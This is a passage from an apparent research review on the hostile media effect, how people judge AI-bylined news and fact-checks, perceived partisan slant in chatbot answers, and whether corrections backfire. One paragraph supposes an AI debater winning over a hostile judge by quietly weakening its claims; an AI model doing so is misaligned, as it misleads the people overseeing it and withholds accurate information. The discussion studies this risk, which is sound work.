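The two meta-analyses disagree about whether people need to care strongly about an issue to see news about it as hostile. Hansen and Kim found a larger effect among more involved people, which fits the failed experiments after the 1980 election. Krismer found no significant difference, but counted involvement as low whenever a study had not selected participants for strong opinions. Such a study could still have included many people who cared strongly.

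### The same text as a student essay

The type of source may explain why people saw support in the death penalty studies but hostility in the television news. Gunther and Schmitt (2004), in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, tested this with a text about genetically modified food, which some readers believed came from a national newspaper and others believed was a college student's essay. A press release from UW-Madison's College of Agricultural and Life Sciences, *Hostile media or fair and balanced reporting?*, describes the readers as researchers who favoured biotechnology and members of a food cooperative that opposed genetically modified food. Neutral readers considered the article fair.

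Each side thought the text favoured the other when it was a news story, but this disagreement disappeared when it was an essay. On some measures, the partisans thought the essay supported their own view. Krismer calculated that the gap between the sides was 0.81 standard deviations for the news story and 0.12 for the essay.

Gunther's explanation is reach, the size of the audience that readers imagine. People tend to think that the media influence others more than themselves, which researchers call the third-person effect. A partisan may therefore worry about how a newspaper article will affect thousands of less informed readers, but have no such worry about an essay that only a teacher will see. In the Beirut experiment, students on each side similarly predicted that the coverage would turn neutral viewers against their side.

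But a newspaper article also has a different kind of author from a student essay. In a 2006 experiment, Gunther and Liebhart tried to separate reach from authorship. Krismer calculates gaps of 0.55 and 0.50 for the high-reach versions and −0.16 and 0.02 for the low-reach versions. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025), which found that an AI byline can weaken the hostile media effect, instead describes the 2006 result in terms of authorship, with readers seeing strong bias in a journalist's article and none in a student's. Krismer's figures therefore do not settle whether reach or authorship matters more.

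Other evidence that reach matters is limited. Across all the studies, Krismer found an average gap of 0.71 for material with high reach and 0.20 for material with low reach, but the difference was not statistically significant and only five estimates were for low reach. Two of those came from a 2012 study by Brubaker, in which the effect was about as large with low reach as with high. If reach does matter, people should see more bias in a chatbot's public reply on social media than in the same answer in a private conversation.

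### Why partisans see hostility

Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart (2004) compared three explanations for why both sides see the same article as hostile. In selective recall, people remember the hostile parts of an article better than the friendly ones. In selective categorisation, both sides remember the same passage but disagree about whom it helps. A supporter of genetically modified food might read "no harm found so far" as casting doubt on its safety, while an opponent reads it as reassurance. In different standards, the two sides agree about which passages help whom, but each considers the other's arguments invalid or irrelevant. A balanced article then seems biased to each side because it gives space to arguments that side thinks don't deserve it.

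The Beirut experiment offers some support for all three explanations. The two sides counted different numbers of favourable and unfavourable references, which could be due to selective recall or selective categorisation, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. To test for different standards, Vallone and colleagues compared the groups again, controlling statistically for what students thought the coverage had contained. The pro-Arab and pro-Israeli students still disagreed about how biased it was. This suggests that they applied different standards, but students' rough estimates of what 36 minutes of television contained are an imprecise measure of what they perceived, so some of the remaining disagreement could come from differences in perception.

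Schmitt and colleagues tested explanations for the hostile media effect on 87 supporters and 63 opponents of genetically modified food. They found that people categorised passages differently and applied different standards, but only selective categorisation appeared to account for the effect. This is a problem for anyone judging an argument, because two people can read the same sentence carefully, remember it correctly and still disagree about which side it supports.

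A fourth explanation is that people see bias because they regard the source as belonging to a rival group. Arpan and Raney tested this with college football in *An experimental investigation of news source and the hostile media effect* (2003). They gave 203 people a balanced story about their home-town team and told each of them it came from the home-town newspaper, a paper in a rival university's town or one in a neutral town. Readers saw less hostility when the story supposedly came from their own town's paper. In a 2007 experiment by Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois, Indonesian students thought an article was biased against Christians when it appeared in a Muslim newspaper and against Muslims when it appeared in a Christian one.

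These results could also arise simply because readers expect a rival's newspaper to be biased and rely on that expectation, as they might with any source that had a poor record. Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz (2022), in *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions*, tried to account for this by asking Americans, two to three weeks before the experiment, what they thought of CNN and Fox News. The 817 participants in their first study then read a short, neutral report, labelled as coming from CNN or Fox, about a police officer who had either killed or saved a civilian.

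For the report on the killing, the label affected how much bias participants saw, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier opinions of the two outlets. Participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative and rated the report's bias from 0 to 4. With each step towards the conservative end, perceived bias rose by about 0.17 points under the CNN label but by only 0.02 under the Fox label. For the report on the rescue, the label made no clear difference. Group identity therefore seems to matter mainly when the content is contentious, because people who simply resented the rival outlet should have seen bias in both stories.

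### Perceived bias and changes in belief

In the same study, the label had almost no effect on people's willingness to share the story on social media. Lo Iacono and Daniel Dores Cruz found similar results in a second experiment, with 819 people and news about COVID-19 rules. People may call a report biased and still treat it much as they would if it came from their own side.

Experiments on the hostile media effect seldom measure whether beliefs changed. Before students watched the coverage, Vallone and colleagues asked them how responsible Israel was, but the paper reports no answers to that question from afterwards. A pro-Israeli student could have rated the coverage as hostile and come away thinking Israel more responsible, less responsible or as responsible as before. The ratings therefore cannot distinguish discounting from no change or backfire.

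A few researchers have measured both perceived bias and belief. Li, Foley, Dumdum and Wagner (2022) ran two online experiments in which people read corrective information in either a conventional news story or a fact-check. One of the corrected claims was a false statement by Donald Trump about gun laws. The fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate than the news story did, but it also made them more likely to see the story and the journalist as biased.

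In *Perceiving Fact-Checks as Biased but Nevertheless Persuaded?*, Chae, Lee and Song tested fact-checks from partisan news outlets in South Korea and the United States. How much bias people saw depended on the outlet's political slant, but the fact-checks still corrected false beliefs. If people in a survey call an AI fact-checker biased, that is therefore weak evidence that they have ignored its corrections.

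## Whether people see an AI source as neutral or hostile

Readers see more hostility in a story when it seems to come from a rival town's newspaper. An AI has no home town and no vote, so people might expect it to take no side. In 2008 the communication researcher Shyam Sundar named this assumption the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume a story is free of ideological bias if a machine chose it.

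The idea grew out of a 2001 experiment in which Sundar and Clifford Nass varied whether a computer or a human editor had supposedly selected the news. Readers thought the computer's selection was of higher quality. But Waddell (2025) points out in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* that they did not find it more credible, likeable or representative.

Few people seem to endorse the heuristic when asked directly. In July 2023, Waddell asked 820 Americans whether a story written by an algorithm must be objective and free of bias. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the average answer was 2.9. A heuristic can still influence people who would reject it if asked, so researchers test this one by giving everyone the same text and changing only the byline.

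### The same text under an AI byline

Cloudy, Banks and Bowman (2021) recruited people with strong views on abortion and showed them a Facebook preview of a news story with a neutral headline about a new report. When the preview named an AI as the author, participants agreed more with the machine heuristic (the belief that machines are fair), and those who agreed more saw less hostile bias. This indirect reduction was larger among people with more extreme views. The evidence for the second step is weaker than for the first, because the researchers could randomly assign the byline but not people's beliefs about machines. People who think machines are fair may also differ in other ways that make them see less bias. The preview also contained no arguments that either side could object to.

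*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* tested a full article in two preregistered experiments (the hypotheses were published before data collection). In September and November 2022, 1,197 Americans read what looked like a USA Today article with three arguments for gun regulation and three against. The byline named a reporter called Charlie Miller, an AI called JAMIE, or both. Readers then rated on a seven-point scale whether the author took a side, for example by opposing gun regulation.

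The AI byline lowered perceived bias by 0.53 points (roughly 0.38 standard deviations) in the first experiment and by 0.38 points (roughly 0.27 standard deviations) in the second. The joint byline had no overall effect in either experiment.

The paper reports that the AI byline worked only on people with negative or moderate attitudes to AI, and suggests that the article exceeded their low expectations. But on the printed attitude scale, 1 means agreeing with statements such as "Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind" and 7 means disagreeing. If the researchers did not reverse the scores before analysing them, the people they describe as negative about AI were the ones who liked it, and the result is what the machine heuristic predicts.

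Jia and Liu (2021), in *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, found no such benefit. In January 2021 they showed 511 Americans five headlines against Donald Trump, five neutral ones about him and five in his favour. Each participant saw all fifteen under a single byline, which credited an algorithm, a staff reporter or both. Participants rated each headline's slant from −5 (strongly against Trump) to +5 (strongly in his favour). The table shows the gap between the average ratings of Trump's opponents and supporters.

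| Headlines | Algorithm | Algorithm and reporter | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Trump | 1.07 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Neutral | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| In favour of Trump | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

In every row, the two camps disagreed more about the algorithm's headlines than about the reporter's. The machine heuristic predicts the opposite, but these differences between bylines were not statistically significant. The paper's abstract reports an effect of the byline on the anti-Trump headlines, but this effect appeared only after Jia and Liu adjusted for people's views of automated journalism, and it still fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

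Waddell tested whether the byline matters more on divisive subjects. Participants read about either the weather or the stock market. Some versions gave only figures, while others added that the temperatures were evidence of climate change or that President Biden's policies had lifted the market. Perceived bias averaged 3.11 out of 7 for the algorithm and 3.22 for the human reporter, a difference that could easily be chance. The byline did not affect the article's credibility more when the content was divisive.

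Waddell also found that many readers do not notice bylines. Half the participants saw a notice before the article saying who had written it, and nearly all of them could later name the type of author. Without the notice, no more than 53% could. Participants in the gun experiments learned about JAMIE in advance, and those who failed to identify the author afterwards were excluded, so the results show the effect of a label that people had noticed. This makes the experiments a reasonable model of talking to a chatbot, but a poor model of reading a news site that puts "generated by AI" in small print.

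Attention alone does not explain the conflicting results, since Waddell found no significant effect on perceived bias even with the notice. Another explanation is that the experiments asked different questions. In the gun experiments, people judged the author, and it is natural to say a program has no opinion on guns. Jia and Liu's table and Waddell's bias ratings concern the text. A reader may believe a machine has no motive to mislead and still think its text is slanted.

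### Less biased but less trusted

People may trust an AI less than a journalist even when they see the AI as less biased. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (Hong, Chang and Tewksbury, 2025) compared political news from human journalists with news from a "news bot", varying how far the outlet's politics were from the reader's. Readers thought the bot was less biased, but they trusted the human journalists more and had more positive attitudes towards them.

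Lower trust in AI is the more consistent finding. Jia and Liu's participants rated the credibility of human authors at 4.19 out of 7 on average and that of algorithms at 3.75. In Waddell's experiment, participants rated the article's trustworthiness at 4.96 on average under a human byline and 4.69 under an algorithm's, and the gap appeared mainly among people who had seen the notice about the author. Graefe and Bohlken's 2020 meta-analysis of 12 experiments also found that people rated news attributed to algorithms as slightly less credible.

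In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) compared this distrust with distrust of political opponents. They used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of each option at once to measure how much each one affects people's choices. They showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented Facebook posts attributed to Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious outlet called "AI News", which participants believed published stories without human involvement. Half the participants chose the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half chose the one they would rather read.

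Participants picked posts from their own side's outlet as the more trustworthy 64% of the time, compared with 41% for AI News and 40% for the opposing side's outlet. The pattern for abortion and immigration was similar to that for veterans and infrastructure, and it held even among people who generally trusted AI. Part of the distrust may come from unfamiliarity, because nobody had heard of AI News. But participants also trusted a post less when its author was an AI rather than a human, by about 11 percentage points on average across the outlets.

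People may trust an AI as little as they trust an opponent without seeing it as one. They may distrust an opponent because they expect it to push its side's claims, and distrust an AI because they expect it to make mistakes. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a claim deserves more weight if an unreliable source would guess than if it would always push the claim. A judge who expects mistakes also has no reason to discount one side's evidence more than the other's. An AI that both parties consider careless may therefore be less of a problem for oversight than one that half the judges consider partisan, even if average trust is the same.

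### AI labels on fact-checks

Fact-checks are a harder test of neutrality than balanced articles because each one contradicts a claim. The Institute for Public Relations summarises an experiment by Myojung Chung and colleagues, who showed 645 Americans a social media post containing misinformation about Democrats or Republicans, followed by a correction from human experts, an AI, a crowd of users, or experts working with an AI.

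Partisans found a correction less credible when it cleared the other party of a false accusation. This bias was significantly weaker when the correction was attributed to an AI or a crowd, but it persisted for experts and for experts working with an AI. As with the gun article, adding people to the AI seems to have removed its advantage in reducing bias. Human experts were still the most trusted source overall.

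The bias can shrink because people believe unwelcome corrections more or because they believe welcome ones less, and only the first helps them accept unwelcome evidence. Suppose partisans rate the credibility of an expert's correction at 5.5 when they welcome it and 4.5 when they do not. If an AI label changes the ratings to 5.1 and 4.9, the unwelcome correction has gained credibility. If it changes them to 4.5 and 4.3, the gap is just as small, but people believe both corrections less. Chung and colleagues found that people trusted experts the most overall, so at least some of the narrowing may have come from people becoming more sceptical of corrections they liked.

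Other studies have found a similar narrowing. Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang (2023), in *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, report that AI labels reduced motivated reasoning about pandemic fact-checks. Moon and Kahlor (2025), in *Fact-checking in the age of AI*, found that partisan bias had less influence on how credible and acceptable people found a fact-check when the label named an AI source instead of a human one. The University of Florida's account of that study suggests that people see AI as objective but flawed, which may lead them to question the text instead of asking whether it suits their side. If this explanation is right, the label makes readers more careful but doesn't necessarily make them trust the AI.

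These experiments come from an overlapping group of researchers, and their main results are about how people rate fact-checks, which can differ from what people believe afterwards. The advantage of AI fact-checks may also depend on people's politics. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) reports that AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about the same to both.

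### When an AI changes the wording

An AI can also rewrite a message that readers would otherwise find hostile, without telling them it has done so. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) used OpenAI's o3-mini model to rewrite ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from MSNBC. They chose the ones that conservatives in a pilot study trusted least. Participants were not told about the rewriting, so the experiments tested the effect of the wording, not of an AI label.

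In the first experiment, the model could only replace emotive words with milder ones. One headline called Trump's "new attack" on the Civil Rights Act "a license to discriminate", and the model changed these phrases to "new criticism" and "a permission to discriminate". The changes did not significantly affect how biased, trustworthy or complete 176 conservatives found the headlines, or how willing they were to consider the argument.

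In the second experiment, the model could rephrase whole sentences in a style that would suit conservatives. The same headline now described Trump's "recent stance" on the Act as "viewed as permitting discrimination". This time trust rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale among 176 conservatives and by 0.16 points among 172 liberals, so the rewriting did not alienate the audience the originals were written for. The effect was strongest among people with little trust in the media.

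The rewritten headlines are easier to accept partly because they make weaker claims. Saying that critics view a policy as discriminatory is a weaker claim than saying that it discriminates. When a separate group of conservatives compared the originals with the second set of rewrites, they said a factual claim had changed in 38% of their judgements, compared with 24% for the word swaps. An AI debater could similarly win over a hostile judge by weakening its claims until the judge no longer objects. This would correct exaggerated claims, but it would also remove information from accurate ones.

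Feroz and Kunst also asked language models to play the participants, giving each simulated reader the age, gender, race and attitudes of a real one. The simulated conservatives responded to the word swaps that real conservatives had ignored. In the second experiment, those played by o3-mini lowered their bias ratings by 0.96 points, compared with 0.34 for real conservatives. Three of the six models also predicted that the rewriting would backfire among liberals, which did not happen. Developers who test an AI's arguments on simulated partisans could therefore badly misjudge how real ones will react.

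### The slant people see in chatbots' answers

Byline experiments hold the text constant, but real chatbots give different answers. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies, and asked Americans to compare the answers and judge their slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that, across 180,126 ratings by 10,007 people, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models significantly favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people perceived nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

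Both sides saw a slant in the same direction, so this is not the absolute hostile media effect. Many Democrats also see the left lean that some Republicans complain about in chatbots, and Bayesian reasoning may justify those Republicans in giving chatbots' answers somewhat less weight. However, agreement between the parties does not prove that the answers were inaccurate. Westwood and co-authors caution that people can perceive a slant in objective, factual information.

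Simply telling the models to be neutral significantly reduced the slant people perceived, particularly among Republicans, and people were more satisfied with the answers. For an AI that has to persuade a sceptical judge, this is easier than changing what people believe about machines. But like the rewritten headlines, a more neutral answer may gain acceptance by leaving out a conclusion that the evidence supports.

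The answers were anonymous, so the ratings measure people's opinions of the text, not of ChatGPT or Gemini as a source. A Republican who rated an unnamed answer as balanced might have rated it differently under OpenAI's name. There is less evidence on trust in AI tools as sources. Shin (2026), in *Where Americans get and trust political information*, notes that researchers know little about how these tools compare with traditional and social media.

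### How chatbots became a partisan matter

Complaints from the American right have mostly been about what chatbots say. Zoizner and colleagues cite studies from 2020 onwards that found that AI systems' output leaned left. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order applies to government purchases, not to the chatbots that the public uses.

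In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall criticises the administration for trying to require AI "free from ideological bias" without explaining how to define or measure such bias. Hall argues that without better tools, technology executives will decide which way their models lean. This could lead to healthy competition between models with different views, or to a media system controlled by billionaires.

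In early 2026, a campaign on the left called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, citing a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political committee that supports Trump. Yet in the 2025 ratings, people saw OpenAI's models as leaning furthest towards the Democrats. Someone can therefore see a chatbot's answers as friendly and its owner as hostile, and a survey that covers only one of these will miss the other.

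### Whether the older results still hold

The strongest evidence that an AI byline reduces perceived bias predates these disputes. The gun experiments ran in September and November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Few participants can have had much experience of a chatbot that answers political questions, or any reason to link one with a party. The later experiments are less favourable to AI. Waddell found no reduction in perceived bias in 2023, and Zoizner and colleagues found that participants distrusted AI News about as much as the opposing side's outlet.

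These studies do not establish a decline, because they used different topics, labels and questions, and Jia and Liu had already found no benefit in early 2021. Showing that politicisation weakened the machine heuristic would require repeating an old experiment with the same article and questions. The gun experiments would suit this well, since their materials are public.

Even an exact repeat would test only a generic machine, because JAMIE had no known owner and no record of earlier answers. A reader who sees the name Grok or ChatGPT may know who runs the company and which party its critics belong to. The name could then make the source seem hostile, as the name of a rival town's newspaper could. Developers could avoid this by hiding the model's name from the people who judge its arguments, as Westwood and co-authors did, but the judges would still see any slant in the arguments. That wouldn't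 work for a public fact-checking bot, because users choose the bot by name.

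## Whether corrections backfire

Evidence from an AI that people believe is biased against them would do more harm if it backfired than if they ignored it, because each good argument would push them further from the truth. For some years many writers treated backfire as an established fact. *Nudges in a post-truth world*, published in 2017, said researchers had documented it many times. Its main illustration was an experiment on 130 students.

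### The original experiments

That experiment comes from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010), which tested how people respond to a correction in an ordinary news story. Undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read mock articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. For some of them, the article also included a paragraph correcting the claim. All of them then rated their agreement with the false belief from 1 to 5. They didn't rate it beforehand, because Nyhan and Reifler expected people to stick to their first answer.

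In autumn 2005, 130 students read an article, attributed to the Associated Press, about a speech in which President Bush defended the Iraq war and spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. The correction described the CIA's 2004 Duelfer Report, which concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of illicit weapons when the United States invaded.

Among the 33 conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Among the other 97 students, agreement was 13% with the correction and 22% without it. In Nyhan and Reifler's statistical model, the correction lowered agreement by about 0.8 points among very liberal students and raised it by about 1.3 points among very conservative ones. They also had some students write about their own deaths first, to test whether fear after the attacks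 of 11 September 2001 was sustaining the belief, but this made no significant difference.

In the spring of 2006 they ran three more experiments with 197 students.

| Topic | False or unsupported belief | Group expected to hold it | Effect of the correction on that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, second version | Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the invasion | Conservatives | Agreement fell |
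| Tax cuts | Bush's tax cuts increased government revenue | Conservatives | Agreement rose from 36% to 67% |
| Stem cells | Bush banned stem cell research | Liberals | No significant change |

The second study therefore found backfire on a new topic but did not reproduce it on the original one. The stem cell correction worked on centrists and conservatives but did not change liberals' beliefs. A further experiment, about a claim in a Michael Moore film on the war in Afghanistan, found no significant effects and is reported only in a footnote.

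Nyhan and Reifler then looked for the missing Iraq effect among the 34 students who called Iraq the country's most important problem, only eight of whom were right of centre. The correction did not reduce the belief among the committed conservatives, and the estimate was in the direction of backfire but not statistically significant. In their review *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) nevertheless describe this as backfire in a subgroup.

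These groups are small. If the 33 conservatives in the first experiment were split evenly, the effect amounts to about five students answering differently. If the correction had no effect, chance would still produce a gap that large in that direction about one time in 25. The tax cut result is based on 60 conservatives and is harder to attribute to chance.

The 2006 experiments also tested whether distrust of the news outlet was responsible. Half the articles carried the name of the *New York Times* and half that of FoxNews.com, and the label made no significant difference to the effect of any correction. Nyhan and Reifler concede that a name at the top of a page may have been too subtle. They also argue that distrust could not explain the 2005 result, since people who distrust a source should ignore it. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, except in the unusual case where a source is more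 likely to make a claim when the claim is false than when it is true.

Their own explanation was motivated reasoning. Someone who encounters an unwelcome fact thinks up arguments against it, and if they try hard enough, they can end up with more reasons for their old belief than they started with.

### Later reports of backfire

Other researchers soon reported similar results, usually in one subgroup of a sample. Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel (2013) corrected Sarah Palin's false claim that President Obama's health reform would set up "death panels". According to Swire-Thompson and colleagues' review, the correction backfired among Palin's supporters who knew a lot about politics. The review also lists backfire effects among Republicans who read about climate change, and among people with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines.

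Some of these studies measured something other than belief. *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2015) used a nationally representative 2012 survey to test a correction of the myth that the flu vaccine can give people flu. The correction reduced belief in the myth, even among people who worried a lot about side effects. But it also reduced those people's intention to get vaccinated, perhaps because the message reminded them of their other worries.

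A 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues became another standard example of backfire. They paid American Twitter users to spend a month following a bot that reposted messages from politicians and commentators on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became significantly more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but that change could easily be due to chance. The experiment suggests that prolonged exposure to hostile sources can backfire, but it does not show that people reject corrections of fact, because the bots reposted opinions and the researchers measured political attitudes.

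### Larger experiments

The most extensive search for backfire was Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, first posted in 2016 and published in 2019. Across five experiments, more than 10,100 people read misleading claims by politicians of both parties, with or without a correction. Wood and Porter chose polarised issues on which backfire ought to appear, but corrections produced it on none of the 52 issues. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

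According to Flynn and Li's summary for the Institute for Public Relations, Wood and Porter suggest that most people avoid the mental effort of arguing against a correction. If so, the mechanism that Nyhan and Reifler proposed can occur but rarely does, because few people reading a news story care enough to think of a rebuttal.

The flu vaccine result also failed to replicate. *The Limitations of the Backfire Effect* (Haglin, 2017) repeated the experiment within a larger study, using the same methods and questions, and found no backfire.

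In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) recorded people's opinions in one survey, then invited them back for a second and gave them evidence for one side or the other. This let the researchers see how people responded to evidence against a view they had already expressed.

Their first experiment, run in June 2016 shortly after the mass shooting at an Orlando nightclub, used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. Participants saw graphs from an invented academic article showing that gun control either reduced or increased gun deaths and assaults. Evidence against gun control lowered support for stricter laws by about seven percentage points among people who had favoured them. Most of the other effects were close to zero, and people's preferences on specific gun policies hardly changed.

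The second experiment used videos about the minimum wage and had 1,169 participants, according to *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. The table shows how watching two videos on the same side changed the hourly minimum wage people preferred, compared with watching one video from each side.

| | Opponents of a higher minimum wage | Moderates | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two videos in favour | +$0.60 | +$1.51 | +$1.40 |
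| Two videos against | −$0.70 | −$0.93 | −$1.70 |

Every group moved towards the evidence. Opponents responded least to the videos in favour, and their estimated response is only weakly significant, but supporters responded most to the videos against.

Guess and Coppock's third experiment repeated a 1979 study in which mixed evidence on the death penalty seemed to push supporters and opponents further apart. They kept the original wording with small updates and added conditions in which the two studies participants read either pointed the same way or were both inconclusive. Again they found no backfire among supporters or opponents. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, 11 of them significantly, and the exception was tiny.

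Even if people move towards the evidence on average, some may move away from it. Guess and Coppock checked for this by testing whether evidence widened the spread of opinions, as it would if people moved in opposite directions. The spread did not widen in the experiments on guns and the death penalty. In the minimum wage experiment, it was wider in one group that saw a video from each side, which could mean that the videos backfired for a few people or that they persuaded some people more than others. Guess and Coppock also suspect that people might react differently in a bitter dispute where each side routinely insults the other, which their calm reports and videos did not test.

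### The wording of the Iraq question

Iraq is the only topic on which several results disagree, and the wording of the questions may explain why. In 2005, students rated a long statement that Iraq had an active weapons programme, the ability to produce weapons and large stockpiles, "but Saddam Hussein was able to hide or destroy these weapons" just before American troops arrived.

A conservative could accept the correction and still agree more strongly with that statement. The correction said that inspectors had found no stockpiles in Iraq and that Saddam had decided in the 1990s to destroy the known ones. Someone who had assumed the weapons were there now had to explain their absence, and the statement offered a way to do so. Higher agreement might therefore partly reflect acceptance that there were no weapons to find.

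In 2006 Nyhan and Reifler dropped the clause about hiding or destroying weapons from the statement, and the passage about destroyed stockpiles from the correction. This time the correction worked on conservatives. But the share of Republicans nationally who believed that Iraq had possessed the weapons had also fallen, from 47% in October 2004 to 41% in March 2006, and fewer conservatives were calling Iraq the most important issue. Nyhan and Reifler could not say whether the new wording or the change in politics was responsible.

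Wood and Porter's early results support wording as the explanation for backfire. The first version of their study tested 36 topics on 8,100 people and found backfire only on Iraq, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2016). That effect also disappeared when the phrasing was simpler. The effect had appeared a decade after the invasion, long after the Bush administration had ended, so it cannot have depended on the political mood of 2005.

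### How noise can look like backfire

People rarely give the same answer twice, even when nothing has changed their minds. Suppose everyone's real belief in a myth is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, but each answer is equally likely to be 2 points too low, correct, or 2 points too high. People will first answer 3, 5 or 7. If a correction then lowers everyone's real belief to 4, they will next answer 2, 4 or 6. One person in nine will go from 3 to 6, which looks like backfire even though everyone's belief fell.

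A researcher who looks only at people with low first answers will be misled further. Those who first answered 3 give second answers that average 4, so the correction seems to have backfired by a point. But unusually low or high answers tend to be followed by more typical ones, which statisticians call regression to the mean. In a control group that saw no correction, people who first answered 3 would give second answers that average 5, so the correction lowered their belief by a point, as it did for everyone else.

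Testing many subgroups is another source of false alarms. If a correction has no effect on anyone, each test at the usual 5% threshold still has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant backfire. A researcher who tests 20 separate subgroups therefore has a 40% chance of finding at least one. The researcher can usually think of a reason why that group would resist the correction.

The published evidence largely fits this account. A 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues found backfire in 37% of results that relied on a single question, but in only 8% of those that combined several questions, which is usually a more reliable way to measure a belief. Corrections also backfired in different subgroups across studies, including conservatives, well-informed Palin supporters and people anxious about vaccines, but no group showed the effect consistently.

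The same research group then tested the idea directly in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022). In two experiments, with 388 and 532 people, participants rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10. The claims ranged from the causes of the gender pay gap to whether Marmite, the British yeast spread, is made of meat. One group received a correction after each claim, and the other received none. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later.

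In the first experiment, people who read a correction raised their rating of a claim by at least two points 12.65% of the time, compared with 24.03% for people who read no correction. A researcher who looked only at the first group would have counted about one answer in eight as backfire. The second experiment showed the same pattern, and no claim in either experiment had significantly more increases of that size with a correction than without one.

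In the two experiments, apparent backfire was more common on claims that people in the control group rated less consistently from one session to the next, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between reliability and backfire. It was no more common on claims that people thought important or had believed strongly, where motivated reasoning should have had the most effect.

The findings don't refute the original result. Nyhan and Reifler asked each student once and compared groups formed at random, so regression to the mean could not have raised the average in one group. Noise could still have made a large accidental gap between small groups more likely. Without a rating from before the correction, nobody can check whether the conservatives who read it already believed more firmly in Iraq's weapons than those who didn't. Swire-Thompson and colleagues' participants were also ordinary online volunteers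 who probably had little at stake in topics like Marmite, so their results are weaker evidence about the most committed partisans.

### Repetition, and the evidence since 2021

Some researchers proposed that corrections could also backfire by making false claims more familiar. To deny that apricot seeds cure cancer, a writer has to mention apricot seeds and cancer together, and people are more inclined to believe things they have heard before. Repetition without a correction does increase belief. In the 2022 experiments, the control group believed the false claims slightly more just because they had read them twice. But corrections seem to outweigh this effect.

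Ecker and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated a 2017 study in which people had appeared to believe vaccine myths more strongly after reading them alongside the facts. They measured each outcome with several questions, which they asked before the correction, straight afterwards and a week later. FORRT's *Misinformation lingers in memory*, an entry in a database of replications, records that no condition increased misconceptions at either time after the correction.

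Another reported backfire effect involved corrections of claims that participants had never heard. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* obtained different results from the original study. It suggests that the earlier corrections seemed odd because people do not normally deny something that nobody has said, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

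Nyhan himself argues in *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) that research and press coverage after the original finding exaggerated how general backfire was. He thinks corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, and that false beliefs survive mainly because this benefit fades or because politicians and the media keep repeating the false claims.

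Researchers still disagree about how much corrections help. In 2023 Chan and Albarracín published a meta-analysis of corrections of scientific misinformation, which some people cited as evidence that corrections fail. Their reply to critics in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2025) reports that corrections had an effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. An earlier meta-analysis had estimated between 1.14 and 1.33. With an effect of 0.39, a randomly chosen person who had seen a correction would have about a 61% chance of holding a more accurate belief than a randomly chosen person who hadn't, compared with about 80% under the earlier estimates. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the strength of the evidence for debunking depends on the statistical method. A backfire effect would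 be negative, and even the lower estimate is well above zero.

Studies still occasionally find reversals. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* reports some signs that a message meant to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour reduced left-wing participants' intentions to engage in it. The paper discusses measurement error and participants guessing what the researchers wanted as possible explanations. A particular message could still backfire with a particular audience, but the large experiments show that this is not the usual response to an unwelcome fact, even among people with a political reason to reject it.

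### Corrections that fade

People can update their beliefs after reading a correction, then drift back towards what they believed before. Psychologists call this belief regression. In Guess and Coppock's experiments on the minimum wage and the death penalty, the effects were smaller but still present at least ten days later.

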